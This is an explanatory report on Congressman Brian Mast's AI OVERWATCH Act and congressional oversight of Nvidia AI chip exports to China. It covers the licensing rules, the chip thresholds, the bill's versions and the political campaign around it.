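# Brian Mast and congressional oversight of advanced AI chip exports

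## Brian Mast, his committee and US controls on AI chips

Brian Mast is a Republican member of the US House of Representatives from Florida and has chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee since January 2025. The committee oversees export controls, the rules on which American goods and technologies companies may sell abroad, and to whom. Since 2022 those controls have covered the specialized chips used to train and run large AI models. Nvidia, a California company, designs most of these chips, and Mast has disagreed with advisers to the president, a fellow Republican, over how many China may buy. In December 2025 he introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that would let Congress review such sales and try to block them.

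Mast served in the Army for more than 12 years before entering politics. In Afghanistan he worked as a bomb-disposal expert under the Joint Special Operations Command, according to his official House Foreign Affairs Committee biography, *Chairman Brian Mast*. In September 2010 he lost both legs when an improvised explosive device exploded in Kandahar. He stayed on active duty while he recovered, sharing his expertise with the National Nuclear Security Administration and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, and later worked as an explosives specialist for the Department of Homeland Security. He first won election to the House in 2016. When fellow Republicans chose him to lead the committee in December 2024, his office promised that "every dollar and every diplomat will put America First" through an overhaul of the State Department's legal authorities (Office of Rep. Brian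 Mast, 2024).

Mast won his own race on November 3, 2026, but his party lost the House and will give up the chairs of all House committees, including his, in January 2027. *Republican Brian Mast wins reelection in Florida's 21st Congressional District* (Romano and Garcia, 2026) reported the Associated Press projection that he had beaten the Democrat James Martin. The win gave him a sixth term (Breckenridge, 2026, *Brian Mast wins reelection in Florida’s 21st Congressional District*). If Mast issued a subpoena in his last weeks as chair, it would probably expire in January, and Democrats would have to issue a new one, according to *House Republicans consider issuing subpoena to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (Peller and O'Brien, 2026). Bills that have not become law when the new Congress convenes will also have to start again.

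### How the government controls a chip export

The legal basis for the chip controls is the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which Congress passed in 2018 as part of that year's defense bill. ECRA lets the executive branch draw up a list of controlled items and require a license to export them. It also covers later reexports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules and issues the licenses.

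An export license is permission to ship a particular item to a named buyer or destination. The exporter applies to BIS, describing the product, the customer and the intended use. BIS sends the application to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which can recommend approval, refusal or conditions. If they disagree, the case goes to an interagency committee, whose Commerce Department chair makes the decision. A department that objects can appeal to more senior panels and finally to the president.

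An application's chances depend heavily on the starting point that BIS sets for its reviewers. Under a "presumption of denial", reviewers reject an application unless there is an unusual reason to grant it, so few companies apply. Under "case-by-case review", they weigh each application on its facts. BIS can switch a product from one policy to the other by publishing a rule, and ECRA exempts the agency from the usual duty to propose the rule first and invite public comment.

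The interagency review is the main check on Commerce within the executive branch, and some evidence suggests it has been weak. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, relayed a report by The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, pushed his staff to approve exports of the H200 to China, sometimes over other agencies' objections. The account is second-hand, but it is consistent with a procedure in which Commerce both receives the applications and chairs the committee that settles disputes about them.

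Congress does not decide license applications, but the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees share jurisdiction over the subject and can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and write new law. ECRA treats license applications as confidential but requires Commerce to give them to a committee with jurisdiction if its chair or senior minority member asks. The scale of chip licensing became public in November 2026, when Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) described released license records. Under existing law, neither committee can stop a license, and Commerce does not have to notify them before it approves a chip sale. By contrast, the president must tell Congress of large arms sales in advance. Bloomberg Law's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) described the oversight that House Republicans wanted for chips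 as "arms-sale style".

The committees have more power over legislation. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), congressional leaders wanted to add three chip-export bills to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill, in early December 2026, and the last consent they needed was from Tim Scott, the Senate Banking chair.

### The H20, the H200 and Blackwell

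Three Nvidia products are reference points in the dispute. The H20 is a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export limits. The H200 is a full-strength chip from the Hopper generation. Blackwell is the generation after Hopper, and the B200 is a typical Blackwell chip.

US rules measure a chip's computing power by its "total processing performance", or TPP, which is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. An H200 performs roughly 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 1,980 × 8, or 15,800. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can read data from the memory beside it, in gigabytes per second (GB/s). The table compares approximate figures from Nvidia's published specifications with the ceilings that BIS adopted in January 2026.

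| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | BIS policy for exports to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | Case-by-case review |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review |
| *Ceiling in the January 2026 rule* | *below 21,000* | *below 6,500* | |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

Both measures matter because training a model and using it place different demands on a chip. Training consists largely of enormous numbers of multiplications, so processing power tends to limit its speed. A finished model generates an answer a fragment at a time, and for each fragment the chip has to read the model's stored parameters from memory again. If those parameters take up 70 gigabytes, an H20 can read them at most 57 times a second, an H200 69 times and a B200 114 times, which limits how fast any single answer can appear.

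The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20 but only a fifth more memory bandwidth. The H20 was therefore poor for training models but rather good for running them, and a control based only on processing power would not capture that difference. The B200 is much better than the H200 on both measures.

### Executive decisions, 2022 to 2026

BIS imposed the first broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022. The controls covered chips that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with the same processing power but slower links. In October 2023 BIS restricted these versions too by dropping the link-speed test and judging chips only by their processing power, in total and relative to chip size. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had little processing power but kept fast memory.

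The Trump administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 by requiring a license for it. In July it said it would grant the licenses, and in August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the government 15% of the revenue. Congress had no formal part in the halt or the reversal.

Trump announced a larger change on December 8, 2025, after a meeting with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. Mast introduced his bill eleven days later.

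The policy took legal form on January 15, 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). For chips below both ceilings in the table, BIS replaced the presumption of denial for China and Macau with case-by-case review. BIS expected about 100 more license applications a year as a result. To qualify, an exporter has to accept a set of conditions:

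- **Supply.** The chip must already be on sale in the United States. Exports may not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- **Volume.** Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the company has shipped of it to customers for use in the United States.
- **Customers.** The buyer must screen its own clients and keep unauthorized parties from using the chips over a network. The exporter must list remote users who are located in, or belong to companies headquartered in, China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
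- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must confirm, on American soil, that the chips perform as the application describes. It may test a sample from each batch.

Some of these conditions are easier to enforce than others. A laboratory can measure a chip's performance, and sales figures show whether a company has kept to the volume limit. It is much harder to establish from Washington who uses a chip after it has been installed in a Chinese data center. For that, the rule relies on the exporter's certifications and the buyer's own screening, though BIS has reserved the right to check what exporters certify.

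The 25% payment came through a separate measure. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) noted that the government raised tariffs on semiconductors with the same performance thresholds alongside the rule. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200, and the easier review applies only to exports from the United States, so a chip bound for China has to enter the United States first, where it is tested and incurs the tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the fee took the form of an import duty.

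Kessler defended the change in a statement that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued with the rule. He argued that controls should evolve with technology and that H200 sales under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

In November 2026 the administration instead tightened controls with a new rule that took effect at once. The rule covers remote access, the use of chips in another country's data center over a network. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that overseas data centers serving companies from China, Russia and certain other countries must now identify their end users. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licenses because officials see a higher risk of diversion there, in which legally exported chips reach a buyer or country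 not allowed to have them. Companies with sales under way had 90 days to obtain the licenses, and Commerce again relied on ECRA to skip advance notice and comment, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council, rather than Commerce, wrote this rule and directed its release, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A few days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Commerce was late in restricting exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Associated Press reported that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing.

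### The position in December 2026

US policy still allows Nvidia to apply for licenses to sell the H200 to China. A BIS rule sets a presumption of denial for applications to export Blackwell chips there, but BIS could relax that rule as quickly as it relaxed its policy on the H200.

In July 2026, six months after the rule, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong despite US approvals, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. By then the obstacle was largely Beijing, which has its own import controls and wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. According to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, Beijing let the first deliveries through to ByteDance and Tencent in August, but most of the chips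 the US had allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland.

Sales then rose before stopping. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts on November 17 that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, but was no longer shipping them and had left them out of its forecast. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) noted that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Harvey Jones, the new chair of Nvidia's board, also gave little detail. In Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), he spoke of "national security dynamics" that were changing the company's market. AsiaOne also reported that around 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because China had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

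Nvidia does not currently sell the H200 to China, but no US rule forbids it. The January policy remains in force, so if Beijing opened its market and Nvidia chose to return, shipments under valid licenses could resume without a new decision in Washington.

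## Mast's case for a congressional check, and what his bill would do

Mast wants Congress to take part in that decision. His bill would make the administration send Congress each proposed license to sell an advanced AI chip to China or another country of concern, then wait at least 30 days before issuing it. Later versions of the bill would also bar sales of the most powerful chips.

### Chips as military goods

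Mast begins his argument with the uses of AI in war. At the start of a hearing on January 14, 2026, he listed military command, intelligence, surveillance, cyber operations, autonomous weapons and nuclear modernization. He argued that dominance in AI can decide "who sees first, who decides first, and who strikes first", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026).

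He gave more concrete examples in a speech to a Republican policy group, which the Ripon Society's *Saying America is in an AI Arms Race* (2026) reproduced. He described swarms of attack drones in Ukraine, analysts who use AI to identify targets and trace supply lines, and enemies who could use it to find gaps in American air defenses. He conceded that Congress normally has no business telling chip companies where to sell, but he made an exception for AI chips because of these uses. He added that he would not sell China a fighter jet or an Abrams tank either.

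Most of the Chinese buyers are private companies, so Mast also has to connect them to the military, and he does this by citing China's fusion of its civilian and military industries. At the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, he argued in June 2026 that computing power sold to China for civilian use is the same computing power that its military uses. He said he would "jump to the conclusion" that any American chips bought by Chinese companies would serve the military too, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *U.S. In 'Indefinite' AI Race With China, Congressmen Say* (2026). This inference is reasonable, because the same data center can run a shopping assistant or a targeting model and the exporter could not easily tell which. But the inference concerns what China's military could do with a company's chips, and Mast acknowledged in January that not every chip sale is a military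 sale.

He considers chips the best place to apply pressure because the American lead there is large. At the Hudson Institute he called them the "keystone in this archway". He told the January hearing that China cannot make cutting-edge AI chips at scale and is lucky if 30 of every 100 it tries to make work. He expected China to overtake the United States if Nvidia sold to China freely. He also thinks a lead in AI compounds, since AI helps to improve AI, so any loss now would be hard to reverse.

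He therefore concludes that Congress should review chip sales as it reviews arms sales. As chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he already examines proposed exports of fighter jets and their engines, avionics and missiles. In the committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025), he promised that Congress would have oversight of chip sales to adversaries "just as it does with arms sales".

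The United States reviews arms sales to friendly countries but does not sell weapons to China at all. If an H200 is like a tank, and any chip in China is available to its military, the natural conclusion is a ban, which is stricter than what Mast proposed for the H200. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Sale Limits to China Is Top Priority for House Chair* (2026) reported that his stated goal in February was "no Chinese military end-users". That goal could still allow sales to a Chinese company that proved it had no military ties.

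### His response to the H200 approval

When Mast's committee announced the bill in December 2025, it did not mention Trump's approval of H200 sales or criticize him.

Mast directed his criticism at the president's advisers and Nvidia. David Sacks, then the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, had publicly agreed with a post claiming the bill would handicap Trump. Mast replied that Sacks was free to recommend H200 sales but said "I advise the opposite", according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). He presented the bill as a continuation of Trump's own limits on chip sales, and had told the January hearing that Trump began the controls in 2019 by blocking exports of advanced chipmaking tools.

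Mast was harsher about Nvidia's Jensen Huang. In a post quoted in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026), he accused Huang and his "paid minions" of fighting to sell millions of chips to "Chinese military companies like Alibaba and Tencent", and offered to debate him anywhere. Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, noted that the Pentagon lists Tencent as a Chinese military company, and that Nvidia has not confirmed any link to the social media campaign against the bill that had prompted Mast's post.

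The committee took up the bill on January 21, 2026, six days after the Commerce Department's H200 rule took effect. Mast now had a new way to reconcile the bill with the president's policy. It "codifies important national security requirements" in the rule, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026). He also opposed a Democratic amendment declaring that H200 sales to China endanger national security, arguing that the amendment would "disregard" the bill's conditions on sales.

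The claim about codifying the rule is partly right. Both the rule and the bill protect supplies for American customers and try to keep chips away from military users. But the bill had both provisions when it was introduced, four weeks before the rule existed. It contains neither the rule's 50% limit on volume nor its laboratory test, and it would cancel every license BIS had issued under the rule.

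### Supporters' reasons

FDD Action, an advocacy group linked to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, made the most detailed case for the bill. Its *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) cited estimates by Chris McGuire, a former US official, that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Exporting three million H200s from the United States to China in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. FDD Action also wanted American customers to come first while chips were scarce.

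FDD Action's example of three million chips is well above the January rule's limit, which Khawam put at nearly 900,000 H200s or their equivalent. That limit is still roughly twice what he expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026, so the concern holds, though the effect would be smaller than the example suggests.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a technology policy group, emphasized that the bill combines tighter controls on adversaries with faster exports to allies. Its president, Brad Carson, called AI chips "strategic technologies with national security implications, not ordinary exports". The group also sent committee Republicans a fact sheet arguing that the bill would advance Trump's own AI plan by speeding up exports to allies, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative economic policy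 group, objected to companies selling off a national advantage for short-term profit.

Some supporters wanted more than the bill offers. Rick Crawford, the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee and a cosponsor, wanted to "starve China of the compute they need to compete". Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Mast's committee, had introduced his own bill to ban H200 sales. He told colleagues that he wished Mast's bill also banned them but valued the delay and the review, Roll Call reported.

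### Which chips and buyers the bill covers

The version the committee approved in January, which Khawam described in detail, has two tiers. In June, Mast submitted a text with the same structure as an amendment to the House's annual defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The exact thresholds and deadlines below come from the June text.

The lower tier consists of "covered" chips, which BIS could license only after notifying Congress. A data-center chip is covered if it falls under BIS's existing classifications for advanced AI chips, or is equivalent to one that does. It is also covered if it meets any of these tests:

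- **Processing power.** Its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more.
- **Processing power for its size.** Its TPP is at least 2,400 with a performance density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Performance density is roughly TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters.
- **Data speed.** Its memory bandwidth is at least 1,400 GB/s, its links to other chips carry at least 1,100 GB/s, or the two add up to at least 1,700 GB/s.

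The H200 easily meets the first test with its TPP of about 15,800. The H20 probably falls short of both processing tests, as Khawam noted, but its memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s is almost three times the threshold, so it would need review too.

BIS would have to refuse every license for chips in the upper tier, which the bill calls "restricted." A chip is restricted if its TPP is 21,000 or more, the threshold BIS set in January, or if its performance density is 21 or more. The H200 measures about 814 square millimeters, which gives it a density of roughly 19 and keeps it just outside this tier. The B200, with a TPP of 36,000, is well inside it. Under the bill, BIS could no longer relax its Blackwell policy by issuing a new rule.

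The bill also restricts any chip that first went on the market after January 1, 2026 and meets either of the processing tests for covered chips. This provision is meant to stop Nvidia from designing another product to fit just under the limits, but it omits the data-speed test. A new chip with modest processing power and very fast memory, like the H20, would therefore go to Congress for review instead of being banned, even though such chips are good at running finished models.

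In the June text, the upper tier's ban has no end date, although Axios described it as a two-year ban on Blackwell sales. BIS could not change the thresholds until 24 months after the Commerce Department sends Congress a required strategy on AI competition with China. After that, BIS could raise them only if a majority of the agencies on the interagency licensing committee agreed, Commerce consulted Congress 30 days ahead, and the change did not harm national security.

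The countries of concern are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The secretary of state could add others from a list of countries under US arms embargoes. The rules apply by the buyer's nationality as well as its location, so a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia would count as a Chinese buyer. They do not cover a Malaysian company that imports chips and rents them to Chinese customers over a network.

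### Licenses, certifications and the 30-day wait

On the day the bill became law, it would cancel every existing license to sell covered chips to buyers from countries of concern. Until 14 days after Congress received the strategy, BIS would have to refuse each new application within one business day. The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so the administration would largely determine how long the freeze lasted.

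The strategy would have to address the main argument for selling to China, that sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Commerce would have to determine whether China would stop or reduce its efforts to make its own AI chips if it could buy American ones.

After the freeze, BIS could again approve individual licenses, but not a general license covering many sales. For each one it would send the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees the application and the proposed license, including the quantity, the buyer and the conditions. It would also have to certify that:

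- enforceable safeguards ensure that the buyer has not supported, does not support and will not support the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern, directly or indirectly;
- the sale will not harm the US defense industry or reduce the supply of chips to American customers;
- the sale will not harm the US lead over the buyer's country in total computing power;
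- the sale will not harm US national security.

The first certification is very demanding. If Mast is right that civilian computing power in China is also military computing power, no official could honestly sign it for a large Chinese technology company. The bill requires BIS to send Congress the analysis behind a certification, but it does not otherwise provide for anyone to test that certification. An administration that wanted a sale could certify it on thin evidence, and Congress would have to pass a joint resolution of disapproval to block it.

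That would be difficult because the resolution must become law before the 30 days are up, so both chambers have to pass it and the president has to sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber has to override his veto. Between July 10 and September 7, when Congress takes its summer break, BIS would have to give 60 days' notice. But the June text does not extend the resolution's 30-day deadline, so Congress would have an extra month to object publicly but no more time to enact the resolution.

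### A license for 100,000 H200s

Suppose the June text became law on January 4, 2027, and Nvidia wanted to sell 100,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company. With invented dates, the process would run as follows:

1. **Classification.** The H200 is a covered chip, so BIS may license it after review. The whole order has as much processing power as about 44,000 B200s, which the bill would ban, but the thresholds apply to each chip and not to the size of the order.
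2. **Cancellation.** Any license that Nvidia already holds for this buyer ends on January 4.
3. **Freeze.** Nvidia applies again, and BIS refuses within one business day. Commerce sends Congress its strategy on March 1, so the freeze ends on March 15.
4. **Agency review.** Nvidia submits a new application on March 15, and the agencies spend seven weeks on it. The conditions of the January 2026 rule still apply. Because of the 50% limit, Nvidia must have shipped at least 200,000 H200s to customers for use in the United States.
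5. **Certification.** On May 3 BIS sends the two committees the application, the proposed license and its certifications.
6. **Congressional review.** BIS cannot issue the license before June 2. A resolution to stop it must be law by June 1. The president can hold a resolution for ten days, not counting Sundays, before he vetoes it. Both chambers would therefore have to pass it by about May 19 to leave even one day for the override, which would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted.
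7. **Decision.** If no resolution has become law, BIS may issue the license on June 2, and Nvidia can ship.

The sale takes five months in this example. The required wait for Congress takes only one of them, and the freeze and the agencies' own review take the rest.

### The exemption for trusted American companies

The bill would loosen controls on exports to most other countries. American companies that BIS designated as trusted could send covered chips abroad without the usual licenses, as long as they or their subsidiaries kept ownership and control of the chips. Khawam gave Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle as examples of cloud providers that might qualify. The exemption would not apply to Hong Kong, Macau or countries under US arms embargoes.

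To qualify, a company would have to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. Owners based in countries of concern could together hold no more than 10% of the company. It would also have to screen its customers, protect its chips against theft and unauthorized remote use, and submit to an annual "audit or attestation". The bill leaves that choice to BIS, and it matters because an attestation could be no more than the company's own statement that it had followed the rules.

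### How the versions differ

In July 2026 Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, got a modified version of Mast's bill into the Senate's defense bill. The table compares the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), as introduced, with the committee's version and the provisions Banks listed in a press release, printed in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

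| | As introduced (December 2025) | Committee version (January 2026; details from the June text) | Senate defense bill version (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blackwell-class chips** | Review by Congress | Ban, with thresholds fixed until 24 months after the strategy | Ban for 18 months |
| **H200** | Review by Congress | Review by Congress | License after certification to Congress |
| **Countries** | China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and Venezuela under Maduro | The same without Venezuela; secretary of state may add others | "Countries of concern" |
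| **Existing licenses** | Canceled | Canceled | Not mentioned |
| **Freeze until strategy** | Yes | Yes | Strategy required; freeze not mentioned |
| **Power to block a sale** | Joint resolution with fast-track rules | Joint resolution without fast-track rules | Not mentioned |
| **Remote access** | No certification | No certification | Commerce must certify that the sale will not facilitate unauthorized remote access |
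| **Trusted US companies** | Exempt | Exempt, with more conditions | Not mentioned |

The committee's version was stricter than the original on Blackwell chips, and Mast said it drew partly on "technical assistance" from the administration. The June text is weaker in one respect, because it omits the original's rules for bringing resolutions to a vote. The original borrowed the Senate's procedure for arms sales, which lets senators force a vote, and gave resolutions priority in the House once a committee had approved them. Without these rules, the leaders of either chamber could let the 30 days pass without a vote.

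Banks had gone further in April, when he and five other senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). It closely follows the House's two-tier text and keeps the certifications and the 30-day wait, but omits the joint resolution. Congress can still pass a law to stop a sale, and without fast-track rules a resolution would be no easier to pass than any other law. The notice matters more than the resolution, because members have to know about a license before they can object to it.

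The ban for the Senate's defense bill would last 18 months, down from two years in the House's, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a press report reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. Banks presented the ban as an extension of Trump's existing policy. Although shorter, his version covers remote access, which Mast's text mostly leaves to the strategy and to the security standards for trusted companies. Commerce would also have to certify that a sale would not divert factory capacity from chips for American customers, a condition that closely follows the January rule.

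## The case against the bill, and its path through Congress

Mast's most powerful opponents were advisers to a president of his own party and the companies that make the chips. They argued that selling some chips to China serves American interests and that the president should decide which ones.

### Dependence on American technology

The administration made this argument before Mast introduced his bill. In July 2025, when it decided to let Nvidia resume H20 sales, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the United States should sell China enough chips for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". David Sacks argued that the sales would stop Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, from having China's huge market to itself and using it to grow and compete abroad.

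The dependence comes largely from software. Many AI developers use CUDA, a set of programming tools that Nvidia makes for its own chips. A Chinese company that switches to Huawei has to rewrite and retest much of its code, so it has little reason to switch while it can buy enough Nvidia chips. If it stays with Nvidia, Huawei loses a sale and programmers who would have found faults in Huawei's tools. Defenders of the sales add that the United States gives up little, because the chips it lets China buy are not the most advanced, as Axios noted.

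Mast objects that the chips would help China's military and intelligence services, regardless of their effect on Huawei. At the committee meeting on January 21, 2026, he accused Alibaba and Tencent of working to spy on the United States and said his bill would keep chips away from "Chinese commie spies", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. However, his bill would also require the Commerce Department to produce a strategy, which could test the dependence argument.

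The argument has weakened since the H200 approval because Beijing held back most of the approved chips. Chinese companies may prefer Nvidia, but their government can overrule them. Any American leverage would also be limited to future purchases, since chips already in Chinese data centers would keep working if sales stopped.

### Revenue, research and Huawei

Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that export controls were strengthening the competitor they were supposed to hold back. On this view, money that would have paid for American research now pays for research at Huawei. In May 2025 Huang told reporters in Taipei that the controls had been "a failure". He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from almost 95% to 50% in about four years, and that Chinese companies had gained government support and a reason to work faster.

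Nvidia applied the same reasoning to Mast's bill in January, saying that the administration's critics were "unintentionally promoting" foreign competitors, according to Briefly's *MAGA targets Brian Mast over AI chips regulation*. Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that in September 2026 Nvidia and its American competitor AMD were still warning that broad restrictions could speed up China's chipmaking and deprive American companies of a large market. Mills called this position plausible but noted that it is also good for both companies' near-term revenue.

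The claim about research is weaker than the claim about Huawei. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia's sales to China were about $17 billion, more than the $13 billion it spent on research and development worldwide. But it made a profit of about $73 billion after paying for that research, so losing those sales to China would cost its shareholders a lot of money without forcing it to cut research.

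Mast responds that China cannot make advanced chips at scale, so Huawei could not replace everything Nvidia stopped selling. That may be true for a few years, but Huang could still be right, because guaranteed customers would help Huawei pay for better factories. Mast is mainly concerned with how much computing power China has while AI is advancing quickly, and Huang with who will dominate the chip market later. Which concern matters more depends on how soon Huawei could catch up and whether the United States can keep China from getting the machines it needs to make advanced chips.

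### The president's freedom to negotiate

Trump has treated chip exports as something he can grant or withhold in his dealings with China. In August 2025 he said he might let Nvidia sell China a version of Blackwell with 30% to 50% less computing power. The text Mast submitted in June 2026 would bar BIS from licensing such a chip, because the ban covers new products well below Blackwell's level. Even an offer of H200s would be worth less to Beijing if Congress had 30 days to object to each license.

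Mast replied that advising the president did not mean agreeing with the president's advisers. He told Axios, in remarks that Briefly reproduced, that his job "is not to be a yes-man to David Sacks" or to Huang. His committee also pointed out that Congress has reviewed foreign arms sales since 1976, and that presidents of both parties have still used such sales in diplomacy.

The comparison with arms sales is accurate for the H200, because Trump could veto a resolution against a sale and would probably prevail, but not for Blackwell, where the bill would replace his discretion with a ban. The bill had no such ban when it was introduced in December 2025, so the objection that it would restrict the president was much weaker when Trump's supporters first made it than it became later.

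### The January campaign

Conservative commentators began attacking the bill on Thursday, January 15, 2026, six days before the committee vote. Laura Loomer, an activist close to Trump, called it "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight". She wrote that the bill would take control of chip exports from Trump and give Congress a veto. She also wrote that if Democrats won the House, their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, could approve sales to China or delay Trump's restrictions.

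Loomer was right that the bill would reduce Trump's control, but wrong about what Democrats could do with it. The bill's review would let Congress object to a sale that the administration wanted to make, but not issue a license. Even with a Democratic House, Jeffries could not stop a sale on his own. Mast said Loomer's argument was not serious and called it Nvidia's lobbying talking points.

Sacks joined in by reposting a message from an account called Wall Street Mav with the word "Correct". The message claimed that "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff were behind the bill, and it accused Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, of hiring former Biden staff to promote it. Reuters reported that Anthropic declined to comment on the claims or the bill. Amodei had publicly opposed H200 sales, comparing them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, but that does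 not show that he or his staff organized the bill. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news organization, pointed out that the bill's sponsor was a Republican committee chair and that it had no Democratic sponsors at the time.

The posts were so similar that they were probably coordinated. In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, written for the newsletter Model Republic, Johnston (2026) found that they shared metaphors and the same misleading account of where the bill came from. More than a dozen accounts posted within 27 hours, and two made the same typing error. Johnston's follow-up, *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*, described a similar 27-hour burst of posts in February against a Florida bill to regulate data centers.

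Johnston concluded that the evidence pointed to a paid operation run by a public relations firm, probably one called Influenceable. This inference from the posts does not identify a client. Mast blamed Nvidia. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican on his committee, blamed "foreign governments and corporate lobbyists". Neither produced public proof of who had paid. Nvidia and other companies that sell chips to China had an interest in defeating the bill.

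The campaign may have backfired. One source told Reuters that the bill's chances of passing had improved after it.

### The committee vote

On January 21 the committee approved the bill 42 to 2. Two Republicans, Rich McCormick of Georgia and Andy Barr of Kentucky, voted no, and a third, Darrell Issa of California, voted present. Axios did not report their reasons. Every Democrat who voted supported the bill, which by then included the ban on Blackwell sales that the two parties had negotiated.

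Davidson told the meeting that the bill carried out Trump's plan for American companies to lead in AI. Mast asked why members would not want to know "what the AI arms dealers want to sell to our adversaries". Their colleagues evidently wanted to know, but the bill still needed time on the House floor. Majority Leader Steve Scalise, who largely controls the schedule, had taken no position. One way around this was to attach the bill to the annual defense bill.

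### GAIN AI and the previous defense bill

Senator Jim Banks had already tried this route with the GAIN AI Act, which would have required companies to offer their advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China or another adversary. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of its defense bill.

Nvidia said the bill addressed a nonexistent problem, because the company never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones. It lobbied, with White House support, to have GAIN AI removed from the final defense bill, according to Faisal. House and Senate negotiators left GAIN AI out of the compromise they released on December 7, 2025. Trump announced the H200 sales the next day.

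Part of the idea survived in the January 2026 rule, which bars exports to China from delaying American customers' orders. According to WBIW, Banks has claimed credit, saying the rule incorporated GAIN AI's "core principles". The defeat still showed that a Senate vote does little to protect a measure when House and Senate leaders later settle the final text in private.

### What the companion bills control

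By November 2026, members of Congress were promoting at least four chip-export bills, described in Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The table adds GAIN AI for comparison.

| Bill | What it controls | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI | Who can buy chips first | Companies offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to adversaries |
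| AI OVERWATCH | Export licenses | BIS refuses licenses for the most powerful chips and notifies Congress about others |
| Chip Security | Chips after export | Companies track the location of advanced chips or monitor their inventory |
| MATCH | Chipmaking equipment | The United States and its allies restrict sales and servicing of advanced machines in China |
| Remote Access Security | Use of chips over a network | Commerce gains powers to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centers |

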